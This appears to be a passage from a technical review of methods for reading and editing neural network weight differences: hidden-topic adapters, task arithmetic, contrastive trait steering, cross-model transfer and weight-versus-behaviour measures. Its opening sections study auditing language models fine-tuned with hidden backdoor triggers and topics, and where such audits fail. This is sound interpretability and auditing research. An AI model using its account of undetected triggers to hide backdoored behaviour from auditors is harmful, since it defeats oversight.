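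After training on 8,760 differences, the adapter scored 4.22 with Qwen3-4B and 4.56 with Gemma3-4B on 100 held-out differences. Both scores beat the method of having the fine-tuned model write a story and another model summarise it. The stories contained details that weren't in the headline, and the summaries sometimes included them. Part of DIT's lead may therefore come more from learning which details belong in a headline than from reading the weights more deeply.

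### What the adapter can't extract

An adapter trained on one task was almost useless for the other. The scores here are again averages on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Adapter and base model | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Topic adapter, Qwen3-4B | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News adapter, Qwen3-4B | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Topic adapter, Gemma3-4B | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| News adapter, Gemma3-4B | 1.16 | 4.56 |

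Goel and colleagues attribute this to small and uniform training sets and suggest using more varied weight differences and questions. Until somebody tries this, DIT is a method for building specialised readers. Someone auditing an unknown model can't be sure that its fine-tuning resembles anything the adapter was trained on.

The researchers also trained adapters to report the trigger's three-digit prefix instead of the topic. None of the 500 answers from five base models was correct, which is what guessing would produce. The adapters failed to extract information that the weights do contain, since anyone with the model could find the prefix by trying all 1,000 possibilities and seeing which one brings out the hidden topic.

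Goel and colleagues compare the problem to a program that outputs "yes" when given one secret password. Someone reading the program can see that it can output "yes" but may find it very hard to work out the password. This could also explain why the trigger searches in the previous section did better. They scored candidate words one at a time and didn't need to produce the trigger directly.

### Is the description faithful?

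Side signals such as scale can't explain DIT's success. All the hidden-topic models in the main test had the same training recipe, and the adapter couldn't have inferred "Harlem Renaissance", a topic absent from its training set, from differences in training length. But the adapter might be acting as a universal trigger rather than producing a description in the usual sense. It could switch on the hidden behaviour, so that the model mentions its favourite topic when asked about its training.

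Goel and colleagues raise a similar possibility when they explain why topics are easier to find than triggers. This possibility would also fit the good results with new kinds of trigger, since an adapter that bypasses the trigger doesn't need to detect which trigger the model uses. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter mainly interprets weight differences or the activations those differences produce.

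Either mechanism could find a hidden topic. The difference between them matters more for changes without a topic to mention, such as a tendency to make subtle mistakes in computer code. A model could have this tendency even if a universal trigger couldn't make it produce text describing it.

Another limit is that the labels give the topic the researchers trained into each model, not what the model actually does. Asking the direct question with the correct trigger earned only intermediate scores, so many models didn't reliably show the behaviour. An adapter can therefore describe the training data correctly but the model's present behaviour incorrectly, just as Khilar's method found the trigger of a backdoor that no longer worked.

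Several tests would help to establish what DIT's answers describe:

- Apply the adapter to a model fine-tuned on varied, ordinary text. Every hidden-topic model in its training set had exactly one topic, so it never learned to answer that there was none.
- Give a model two topics behind separate triggers and check whether the answer includes both.
- Remove the hidden behaviour by further training and check whether the answer changes.
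- Find the part of ΔW on which the answer depends, restore its base weights and check whether the hidden behaviour disappears as well.

Without such tests, a user can't tell from the wording that an answer is wrong. For a model trained on the Vietnam War, one answer was "The Great Wall of China", which is as fluent and specific as a correct one. Talking to the model may not expose the error, because the true topic appears only after a trigger that the adapter can't supply. Having a likely topic would still make the trigger easier to find, because an automated search could try many prompts and check each reply for signs of that topic.

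## Does adding or subtracting a weight difference transfer what was learned?

Researchers can test what a weight difference ΔW contains by applying it to a model, instead of asking a second model to describe it. If ΔW encodes an adaptation, adding it to another model should add the new behaviour, and subtracting it should remove that behaviour.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, made this into a general method. They gave the name task vector to the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, taken over all the weights:

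$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

An edited model has the weights $\theta + \lambda\tau$, where $\lambda$ is a scale chosen on held-out data. Adding $\tau$ to its own base with $\lambda = 1$ rebuilds the fine-tuned model, so it is not evidence of transfer. The test is informative when $\lambda$ is negative, when several task vectors are added to one model, or when $\theta$ is a model that $\tau$ didn't come from.

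The small brightness network shows why the outcome isn't guaranteed. One fine-tuning step in the third section raised its output for the picture (1, 1) from −1 to +1. Subtracting the same ΔW from the base gives activations of 2 and 5 and an output of −3. The two edits have equal and opposite effects here, but only because both units stay active. Subtracting six times ΔW turns unit 1 off and gives an output of −10, instead of the −13 expected if the output kept changing linearly.

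### Forgetting tasks and combining them

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and satellite pictures. They subtracted each task vector from the base model and measured accuracy on that task and on ImageNet, which served as the control. These are the averages for the largest model:

| Edit to the base model | Task to forget | ImageNet |
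|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector with the same magnitude in each layer | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Training to increase the task's loss | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The task vector lowered accuracy on the target task by 45.8 points and the random vector lowered it by 3.9, while both lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) accounts for this trade-off by reporting the lowest target-task accuracy at which the model keeps at least 95% of its accuracy on the control task.

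The method also worked on text. Subtracting a vector trained on toxic comments cut GPT-2 Large's share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss in its ability to predict ordinary text. A random vector left the share at 4.8%. But a model that produces less toxic text may still have the knowledge behind it. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that fine-tuning a language model and then subtracting the resulting weight change did not remove all of its harmful knowledge.

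Adding task vectors also worked, with a CLIP model given two of them keeping on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, and the best model with all eight keeping 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that the vectors interfere so little because they are nearly at right angles to each other. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* also treats near-right angles as the condition for addition to work, but warns that the components can interact in ways that a linear account doesn't predict.

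Right angles are in fact no guarantee. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of a model's output at the base weights, then adding two task vectors together produces, besides their separate effects, an interaction of about

$$\tau_1^\top H\, \tau_2$$

The interaction term between two task vectors can be large even when $\tau_1 \cdot \tau_2 = 0$. A linearised model, which replaces the network with its linear approximation around the base weights, has no such term. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) applied the same task vectors to linearised CLIP models. Accuracy after addition dropped significantly, so ordinary task arithmetic depends partly on the nonlinear part of the function. Negation worked better in the linearised models.

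### Subtracting opposites

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning did. One trained on toxic comments probably also contains the length and style of internet comments, along with any drift due to the training recipe. To isolate the behaviour, one can fine-tune a second model from the same base on opposite data and subtract it from the first. Suppose the two models have the weights

$$\theta_+ = \theta_0 + g + r_+ + b, \qquad \theta_- = \theta_0 + g + r_- - b$$

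where $b$ is the effect of the behaviour, $g$ is whatever both runs have in common, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ come from the other peculiarities of each dataset. Then

$$\theta_+ - \theta_- = 2b + (r_+ - r_-)$$

Subtracting one run's weights from the other's always cancels the base weights. The effects of format, length and general drift cancel only to the extent that they are the same in both runs, which requires datasets that match in everything except the behaviour.

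In the small network, suppose one copy learns to answer "yes" to the picture (1, 1) and another learns to answer "no", while weight decay shrinks the base weights by 10% in both:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.9 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The decay has gone, and what remains is twice the step towards "yes". Now suppose that the "no" example had been the picture (1, 0) instead. The result would be

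$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

which responds twice as strongly to the left half of a picture as to the right. That preference comes from the choice of pictures and has nothing to do with the answers.

Run-to-run noise doesn't cancel either. If each run adds independent noise of the same size, the contrast has $\sqrt{2}$ times as much noise as either task vector. The behaviour's part doubles, though, so the contrast's signal-to-noise ratio is still $\sqrt{2}$ times as high. Giving both runs the same seed and order of questions may reduce the noise further. Over a long run, the cancellation also becomes less exact, because the two models' weights diverge and the same example produces different gradients in each.

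Ilharco and colleagues had already used such a contrast to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data. They took the vector from training on labelled Amazon reviews, added the vector from training to predict Yelp text, and subtracted the vector from training to predict Amazon text. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% after fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews.

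### Contrasts of character traits

Fierro and Roger (2025) applied the idea to the behaviour of chat models in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* and called it contrastive weight steering. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for their own method in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, so their paper is a useful outside test of it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three traits: evil, making things up, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

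To get opposite datasets, they asked a model the same 20 questions under instructions that either induced or suppressed the trait. They fine-tuned one copy on each set of answers, subtracted one copy's weights from the other's, and multiplied the difference by a factor of up to 20. They compared this method with a plain task vector, made only from the answers given under the trait-inducing instructions, and with activation steering, which applies a steering vector in one layer and leaves the weights unchanged. Another language model scored the edited models' answers from 0 to 100 for the trait. For each method, the researchers report the setting that produced the highest trait score while keeping the answers reasonably coherent.

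The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without edits, Llama solves 77% and Qwen solves 79%.

| Model and trait | No edit | Steering added | Task vector added | Contrast added | Maths, contrast added | Maths, contrast subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0 | 14 | 96 | 91 | 74% | 77% |
| Llama, making things up | 17 | 62 | 95 | 99 | 36% | 0.3% |
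| Llama, sycophancy | 4 | 64 | 90 | 87 | 77% | 78% |
| Qwen, evil | 0 | 9 | 74 | 66 | 77% | 16% |
| Qwen, making things up | 11 | 89 | 74 | 100 | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4 | 90 | 60 | 91 | 64% | 80% |

The contrast added more of the trait than steering did in all six cases, although barely so for sycophancy in Qwen. It also removed more. Under instructions to show the trait, the unedited models scored between 65 and 98. Subtracting the contrast brought this down to between 0 and 25, while steering in the opposite direction left between 11 and 79. (Steering had a narrower search, with five strengths against eleven. For sycophancy in Llama the best strength was the largest one tried, so a stronger setting might have done better.)

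Subtracting a weight difference can have worse side effects than steering. Steering never lowered scores on the mathematics problems by more than 7 points, whereas subtracting the contrast for making things up left Llama almost unable to solve any. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 68% to 64%, so the edit seems to have damaged how the model writes out an answer more than what it knows. Perin and colleagues don't give a cause. The answers that avoided inventing facts may often have been refusals, and subtraction would then have taught the model to decline. Their procedure matched the questions in the two datasets but didn't require the answers to match in length or format. Any such differences that didn't cancel were multiplied along with the trait, by 4 to 6 in Llama and 10 to 18 in Qwen.

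These results also show that the models' responses to edits are far from linear. Adding the evil contrast to Qwen lowered its mathematics score by 2 points, while subtracting it at the same strength lowered the score by 63. The effects of combined edits were no more predictable. When the researchers subtracted all three plain task vectors from Llama at once, its mathematics score fell to 33%, although subtracting any one of them alone had left it at 75% or higher. Its score for making things up was 45, compared with 26 when they subtracted only the vector meant for that trait.

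The table can't show whether a contrast is better than a plain task vector, because the two were trained differently. The task vectors came from five passes through the data, and the contrasts from at most 100 steps at a fifth of the learning rate. A fair comparison would take the task vector from the positive run in the pair that produced the contrast, and search the same range of scales for both.

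### Moving a difference to another pretrained model

All these edits go back into the model family they came from. A harder test is to add the difference to a model with the same architecture but different pretraining. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, took task vectors from a CLIP model trained on one collection of captioned images and added them to a CLIP model trained on another. The accuracies are averages over eight tasks:

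| Edit to the second model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2% |
| Task vector added unchanged | 54.2% |
| Task vector with its units renumbered to fit | 63.7% |
| Task vector rotated to fit | 80.0% |
| Direct fine-tuning on the task | 92.9% |

Son and colleagues found that adding the task vector unchanged did harm. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no effect from the same test on models trained on the same two collections, 54.8% against 54.4% over five tasks. The results probably differ because Rinaldi and colleagues tuned the vector's scale on validation data, which can shrink a harmful vector to almost nothing, while Son and colleagues added it at full strength.

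Renumbering hardly helped in either study, but rotation recovered more than half of what direct fine-tuning gains. This fits with the fact that a transformer's residual stream can be rotated freely. Son and colleagues found that the two base models' activations were very similar by CKA, but the cosine similarity between matching activations was close to zero until they applied a rotation.

Their method follows from the formula in the third section, where ΔW is a sum of products of an error signal and an input. Moving it to another model means translating both factors. The researchers run the same labelled images through both base models, find the rotation $R_{\text{in}}$ that best maps one model's layer inputs onto the other's, and find a second rotation $R_{\text{out}}$ for the gradients at the layer's output. The translated difference is

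$$\hat\tau_B = R_{\text{out}}^\top\, \tau_A\, R_{\text{in}}$$

Both rotations are necessary. With 100 labelled images, translating only the inputs gave 61.2%, which is worse than no edit. Translating only the outputs gave 70.5%, and translating both gave 79.7%. The rotations can also be rectangular, so the method works between models of different widths, whose weights can't be subtracted from each other.

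How well a weight difference transfers depends partly on which weights it includes. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) also used rotations to move task vectors between vision transformers. Vectors limited to the attention embedding layers or to LoRA matrices transferred better than vectors taken over all the weights.

Rinaldi and colleagues use the target model's gradient differently, to filter the task vector. They keep an entry only if it points in the direction that lowers the target model's loss on a few labelled examples, and set the rest to zero. With one example per class, this raised accuracy from 54.4% to 64.5%. They also transferred a task vector between two differently trained versions of the language model T5. The target model scored 43.5% without the task vector, 42.1% with the unfiltered vector and 58.5% with the filtered one, still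 far below the 89.4% from fine-tuning.

It is less clear that these gains come from the source model. If $g$ is the gradient and $m_i$ is 1 for the entries that survive and 0 for the rest, then to first order the target model's loss changes by

$$-\lambda \sum_i m_i\, |g_i|\, |\tau_i|$$

which is never positive, *whatever* $\tau$ is. A random vector filtered in this way would also lower the loss, because the gradient supplies the signs. The researchers did try a random filter, which had no effect, but that randomises the wrong part. The telling control would shuffle the task vector and keep the real filter. Their comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same few examples is some reassurance. It reached 59.9% with one image per class, so the source vector probably contributed something.

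This doubt applies less to the rotation method. A random matrix is still random after a rotation on either side, so the rotations alone can't supply the task knowledge.

### Different edits with the same effect

When adding a difference produces a behaviour, it proves that the difference is sufficient for that behaviour, in that model and at that scale. It doesn't show which entries were needed. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors saved after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning worked about as well in addition as the final ones, so much of the later movement was unnecessary for the result. (Other tests narrow a difference down by restoring single layers or keeping only its dominant direction.)

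A successful transfer also doesn't show that the behaviour has a single mechanism, because weight edits with very different structures can have nearly the same measured effect. Perin and colleagues' own method involves no fine-tuning. It averages the activations for answers with a trait and for answers without it, then adds a rank-one matrix to the output matrices of some attention layers. This matrix writes the difference between the two averages into the residual stream. In Llama, changing six layers this way gave a sycophancy score of 95, compared with 90 for the task vector, which came from training every linear layer.

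In an even clearer case, from mathematics, Takehi and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-6 Astra the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and asked it to improve them without training. The small model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced this to one internal direction and subtracted that direction from parts of two layers, which raised the small model's score on the MATH-500 problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

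*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. The score rose by a similar amount, from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, but Claude's edits all acted at the output, a different part of the network. They made the model's word choice more random and changed how likely it was to produce the word "Wait" and the marker that ends its reasoning. The added randomness alone raised the score to about 21%.

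Both edits could have worked by removing an obstacle to abilities the model already had, without encoding any mathematical knowledge. Consistent with this, no edit helped in Kundu's second test, on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely repeats itself. Adding a task vector could also produce a large gain this way, for example if fine-tuning had mainly taught a model to answer in the format the test accepts.

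### Controls for weight addition

The usual control, a random difference of equal norm, is weaker than it looks. A random matrix spreads its norm over all directions, while fine-tuning tends to concentrate it in a few. For a square matrix with $d$ rows and Frobenius norm $F$, the largest singular value is about

$$\frac{2F}{\sqrt d}$$

if the entries are random, and exactly $F$ if the matrix has rank one. With $d = 4{,}096$, the rank-one matrix can push an activation 32 times as far. A random difference may therefore do nothing simply because it never pushes hard in any direction.

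Shuffling the entries of the real weight difference preserves their sizes, which controls for the effect of a few very large entries, but it also destroys the difference's concentration in a few singular directions. A stricter control would keep the singular values and replace the singular vectors with random ones. If applying this randomized difference has no effect, the original directions must matter.

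Testing whether an edit is specific to its task requires a weight difference from an unrelated task with the same recipe and format; random directions are not enough. Ilharco and colleagues came close to such a test when they searched 427 public T5 models for task vectors that would improve four fine-tuned language models. Even the best vector for each task added only 0.5 points on average, so vectors from other models were a poor substitute for training on the task itself.

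Perin and colleagues' results for their own edits show why this control matters. In Qwen, subtracting the edit for evil lowered the evil score from 70 to 0.17, and subtracting the edit for making things up lowered it to 0.02. Because an edit built for another trait worked at least as well, the first result doesn't show that the evil edit specifically removed evil. All these tests began with an instruction to show the trait, so an edit that merely made the model ignore such instructions would suppress every trait. Testing the edits on a model that shows the trait without being told to would reveal whether they remove the trait or only make the model ignore the instruction.

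## How well does a weight difference predict a difference in behaviour?

The two repairs to Qwen3.5-0.8B in the previous section changed different parts of the network but raised its mathematics score by similar amounts. This result doesn't fit the assumption that networks behave alike when their weights are close and differently when their weights are far apart. Most interpretations of weight differences depend on that assumption, and *Hyper-Representations* (2024) points out that methods that work directly on weights often rely on a similar one, sometimes without stating it. For a single layer, a short calculation shows when the assumption holds.

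### Weighting a difference by the inputs

If two layers receive the same input $a$, their outputs before any ReLU differ by $\Delta W a$. The squared length of this change is

$$\|\Delta W a\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big(\Delta W\, a a^\top \Delta W^\top\big)$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Averaging over many inputs affects only $a a^\top$, so the mean squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W a\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big(\Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^\top\big), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\,[a a^\top]$$

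The matrix $\Sigma$ is the uncentred second-moment matrix of the inputs. Its diagonal entries are the mean squares of the inputs, and its other entries are the mean products of pairs of inputs. "Uncentred" means that the inputs' means are not subtracted, because a weight change can affect the output even when the input is constant.

Suppose a layer has two unrelated inputs, one typically about 10 in size and the other about 0.1. Then

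$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

Changing a weight by 0.1 on a strong input, with mean square 100, gives a mean squared output change of $0.1^2 \times 100 = 1.0$. Changing a weight by 5 on a weak input, with mean square 0.01, gives $5^2 \times 0.01 = 0.25$. The second change is 50 times larger in Frobenius norm but has a quarter of the effect on the output. The Frobenius norm reliably predicts the size of the effect only if all input directions are equally strong.

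The same problem arises whenever engineers compress a language model by storing each weight with fewer bits, where ΔW is the rounding error. Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *QuIP*, choose the rounding that keeps the trace formula small. Suppose two weights of 0.4 have to become whole numbers, and their inputs are always equal. Rounding both to the nearest whole number gives 0 and 0, and for inputs of 1 the output is off by 0.8. Rounding one of them up to 1 reduces the error to 0.2, although the norm of ΔW rises from 0.57 to 0.72. Their method makes such trades throughout a layer. In their average-case analysis of OPT language models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the output error is at most 65% of the error from rounding every weight to the nearest value.

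The layer inputs in those models are much stronger in some directions than in others. In the vast majority of layers, fewer than a quarter of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ exceeded 1% of the largest. A weight change along most input directions therefore has less than a hundredth of the effect of an equal change along the strongest one.

*Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* (2026) proves that no measure that treats all directions in weight space alike can correct for differences in how strongly they affect behaviour. In one example, a weight change with a norm of 1 can have an effect anywhere between 0.01 and 100, so even the best single conversion factor, 1, can be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

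### Whose inputs?

When two networks are trained on different datasets, there are at least two candidates for $\Sigma$. If the strong input is weak in the other dataset and the weak input is strong, the scores of the same two weight changes go from 1.0 and 0.25 to 0.0001 and 2,500.

With the new data, the formula measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to what it was learning, while with the old data it measures how much fine-tuning disturbed what the network could already do. The value for the new data will often be higher, because under plain gradient descent the rows of ΔW are sums of the new inputs. Researchers should report both values and name the datasets.

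An average over inputs can also be small even when the layer's response to a rare input changes a lot. If a backdoor's trigger occurs once in a million inputs, a squared change of 10,000 in the layer's response to it adds only 0.01 to the mean.

### From one layer to the whole network

The formula is exact only if both layers receive the same inputs, a condition that *QAM-W* (2026) states. If earlier layers have also changed, the changed inputs add a separate error, which *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) estimates with a second trace formula.

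Later layers can also cancel a change. In network C from the first section, the two activations for the picture (1, 1) rise by 2 each, a squared change of 8, and the changes cancel in the output. *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity* allows for this with a second matrix $B$, which weights the directions of the layer's output:

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(B\, \Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^\top\big)$$

For the small network, the appropriate $B$ has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Network C then scores zero whatever the inputs.

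The simpler formula is still useful in practice. *Any-Rate* (2026) reports that a layer's error doesn't exactly predict how well a compressed language model predicts text, but that it ranks settings correctly when their layer errors clearly differ. The effects of fine-tuning may be harder to predict, because its weight changes tend to line up with particular inputs, while rounding errors from compression are more scattered.

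The alternative is to compare whole networks by their outputs. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, define the distance between two networks $f$ and $g$ by

$$\|f - g\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,|f(x) - g(x)|^2$$

and find that a few hundred examples usually estimate it to within a few percent. They compared this with the distance between weights while a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Early in training, a given movement in the weights changed the function more than it did later. From one pass through the data to the next, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of training, so the passes that moved the weights furthest tended to change the function least. The distance from the starting weights did rise with the distance from the starting function, but the relation between them changed as training went on.

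They also trained three networks from independent random starts on 5,000 images. The weights began far apart and moved further apart, while the functions the networks computed began almost equal, followed nearly the same path at first and separated only later. The researchers didn't align the units across networks, so part of the distance between the weights could come from the arbitrary numbering of units. Numbering can't explain why the relation between weight difference and function difference changes within a single run, because the units keep their numbers throughout.

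### Can weight changes predict forgetting?

A network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one. If the size of a weight difference predicts behaviour well, it should predict how much the network forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this on a small network trained to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They fine-tuned copies on the digits alone, using supervised learning or reinforcement learning, and measured the loss of accuracy on clothing. For each candidate predictor, they fitted a curve and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

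| Change from the base network | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities on the new task (KL divergence) | 0.96 |
| Weights, largest singular value of ΔW | 0.58 |
| Weights, weighted by their influence on the old task | 0.58 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |

Some networks forgot little of the old task even though their weights had moved a long way, while others forgot after only a small change. Weighting the changes by their influence on the old task, which takes the inputs into account, predicted forgetting better than the plain L1 distance, but no better than the largest singular value, which needs no data.

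The researchers also looked at how many weights had changed, as Mukherjee and colleagues had. In the researchers' own experiments, the apparent sparsity came from the coarse bfloat16 format. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically but the sparsity disappeared. This suggests that rounding explains at least some of the unchanged weights after reinforcement learning.

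A change in outputs unsurprisingly predicts behaviour better than a change in weights, since outputs are behaviour, but this result is less certain outside the small network. In language models, the $R^2$ for KL divergence was 0.71. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting after training on one dataset and often a negative one after training on another, with only six results for each combination of model and task.

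Evidence from larger models also suggests that the form of ΔW only weakly predicts behaviour. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compared language models after reinforcement learning with either the AdamW or Muon optimiser. The weight differences varied substantially in their norms and in how many directions they were spread across, but neither optimiser systematically caused more forgetting.

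### The 2019 paradox

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner found the widest mismatch between weights and behaviour. They compared 329 ResNet20 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 20 larger ResNet50 classifiers trained on ImageNet. Of the ResNet20 networks, they trained 104 from random weights, varying the batch size, initialisation, learning rate and image augmentation. They produced the other 225 by training for ten more passes through the data, with different distortions added to the images.

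They tested every network on eight distortions: lower contrast, coloured lighting, blur, altered brightness curves (gamma) and four kinds of noise. Most distortions came in several strengths, so each network had a list of accuracies. They measured how similarly two networks behaved by correlating their lists, and how similar their weights were by averaging the correlations between matched kernels.

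They had expected the two measures to agree. Some pairs did, but many didn't:

| Pair of networks | Correlation of kernels | Correlation of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, N16 and N17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, N14 and N15 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, N14 and N20 | 0.99 | −0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, N01 and N10 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, N01 and N04 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned on varied contrast; fine-tuned on all distortions | 1.00 | 0.00 |
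| ImageNet, fine-tuned on all distortions; trained on all from random weights | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The researchers describe some of the closest pairs as more than 99.9% correlated.

The two ImageNet rows suggest that kernel correlation followed the starting weights, while behaviour depended more on the training images. All the networks fine-tuned from one base had nearly identical kernels, whichever distortions they had trained on. The network trained on all distortions from its own random start had kernels that looked unrelated to theirs, but it behaved like the fine-tuned network that had seen the same distortions. For the 20 CIFAR-10 networks with full results in the paper, every kernel correlation is either at least 0.99 or at most 0.31, as one would expect if the measure mainly separated pairs with a shared start from pairs without one.

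### What symmetry explains and what it doesn't

Symmetries could explain why some pairs of networks have low kernel correlations but behave similarly. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner matched the kernels in each layer, but this doesn't put the inputs of those kernels in the same order. The problem is clearest for ResNet50's 1 by 1 kernels. These have only one weight per input channel, so a correlation has to be computed across the input channels, whose order differs between independently trained networks.

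Chance alone would then produce correlations of about the observed size. For unrelated lists of 128 weights, the correlation is typically around 0.09, and the best of 512 candidates reaches about 0.27. Longer lists give lower values. The paper has no baseline from untrained networks, so the 0.13 in the last row could mean that the method found no correspondence, even if one existed.

The measure of behaviour is also coarse, because two networks can have the same accuracy at every level of blur and still misclassify different images. Very strong distortions probably reduce the accuracy of nearly every network, which would also raise the correlations. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore far from proof that two networks compute the same function.

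Symmetry can't explain the opposite cases, in which networks with nearly identical kernels behave differently. Networks with the same architecture and weights always compute the same function, so either the small differences between the kernels must matter or something outside the kernels must have changed.

A copying experiment suggests that small weight differences can affect behaviour. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner copied the weights of the layer that had changed most in the ResNet50 fine-tuned on all distortions into the base network. The layer has 66,048 parameters, about 0.2% of the network. Accuracy improved for every type of distortion, and the average rose by 2 percentage points to 55%. Copying all the convolutional layers reproduced the fine-tuned network's performance, even though the base network kept its own output layer.

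The input-weighted formula helps explain this. Two sets of weights with a correlation of 0.999 can still differ by about 4.5% of their norm, and that difference may act on strong inputs. For example, two units with weights (0.1, 5) and (−0.1, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.9992. For the input (10, 0.1), which is typical in the earlier example, they compute 1.5 and −0.5, so after ReLU the first unit is active and the second outputs zero.

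The measured difference in behaviour also depends on the test images. The researchers had fine-tuned the ImageNet networks on different distortions. All the networks had accuracies between 69% and 73% on undistorted photographs, and the large differences appeared only on distorted ones. Someone who used only undistorted photographs to estimate $\Sigma$, or to compare outputs, could easily have missed these differences.

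### Do later studies find the same thing?

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the 2019 study. The forgetting experiment comes closest, since it found that some large weight changes had little effect on behaviour and some small ones had a large effect.

Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, found part of the pattern in recurrent networks. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as remembering a value through a delay, and measured the distances between their weights in a way that ignores how the units are numbered. When they made a task harder, the networks trained on it were more alike in their activity over time and in their responses to sequences twice as long as those in training, but their weights were further apart.

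Huang and Rajan suggest that a hard task forces a network's weights to move further from their random starting values, so different runs end up further apart. Growth in the weights alone could have a similar effect, because two unrelated sets of weights end up twice as far apart if both double in size. The relation between weights and activity also depended on what the researchers varied. Wider networks were more alike in weights, activity and behaviour when the researchers held constant how strongly training reshaped the networks' features.

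The distance between repeated runs may therefore depend on how hard the dataset is, so a baseline measured on an easy dataset could be too low for a hard one.

### Two ways to compute 2x + 2

Networks with the same outputs may compute them differently. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) trained 100 ReLU networks to turn a number $x$ into $2x + 2$. Each had one input, hidden layers of 8, 4 and 8 units, and one output, with 101 parameters. A network could double the input and then add 2, or add 1 and then double the result, and get the same answer for every $x$.

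To tell the two procedures apart, the researchers measured how quickly each network learned new functions. A network that doubles $x$ and then adds 2 only has to change its multiplier to compute $4x + 2$, but must also change the number it adds to compute $4x + 4$. A network that adds 1 and then doubles should learn $4x + 4$ faster, because this equals $4(x + 1)$ and only the multiplier has to change. The researchers used six such pairs of targets, with multipliers from 4 to 20, and assigned a procedure to a network if it learned the target predicted for that procedure faster in at least five pairs.

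This test assigned $2x + 2$ to 13 networks and $2(x + 1)$ to 54, and left 33 unclassified. If the result for each pair were an independent coin toss, the test would classify only about 22 of the 100 networks. But the pairs are unlikely to be independent, because a network that adjusts its added constant quickly for one pair will probably do so for the others. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a consistent difference in learning speed than of two separate procedures.

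The researchers aligned the networks' units using the Hungarian algorithm before comparing weights. Networks assigned the same procedure had only slightly more similar weights than networks assigned different ones, and the difference was too small to classify a network reliably. Their poster abstract, *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm* (2025), describes the distinction between procedures as not evident in the weights, while the full paper describes it as weakly reflected in them. Activations and accuracy didn't separate the groups reliably either. Two further experiments, each with 60 convolutional networks that classified images of shapes, gave similar results.

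Alignment may have hidden some of the similarity. The researchers chose the best order of units separately for each layer, so a unit could be matched with one unit when they compared its incoming weights and another when they compared its outgoing weights. They don't mention equalising the scale of the units, and differences in scale can also affect the matching in ReLU networks.

They next trained a second model to predict the assigned procedure from all 101 parameters. With 80 networks for training and 20 for testing, its best accuracy over 100 random splits was 65%, compared with about 54% for always guessing the most common label. This isn't strong evidence that the weights lack the information, because the training set was small and the linear reader that Horwitz and colleagues tested on 500 networks with independent starts also did no better than chance.

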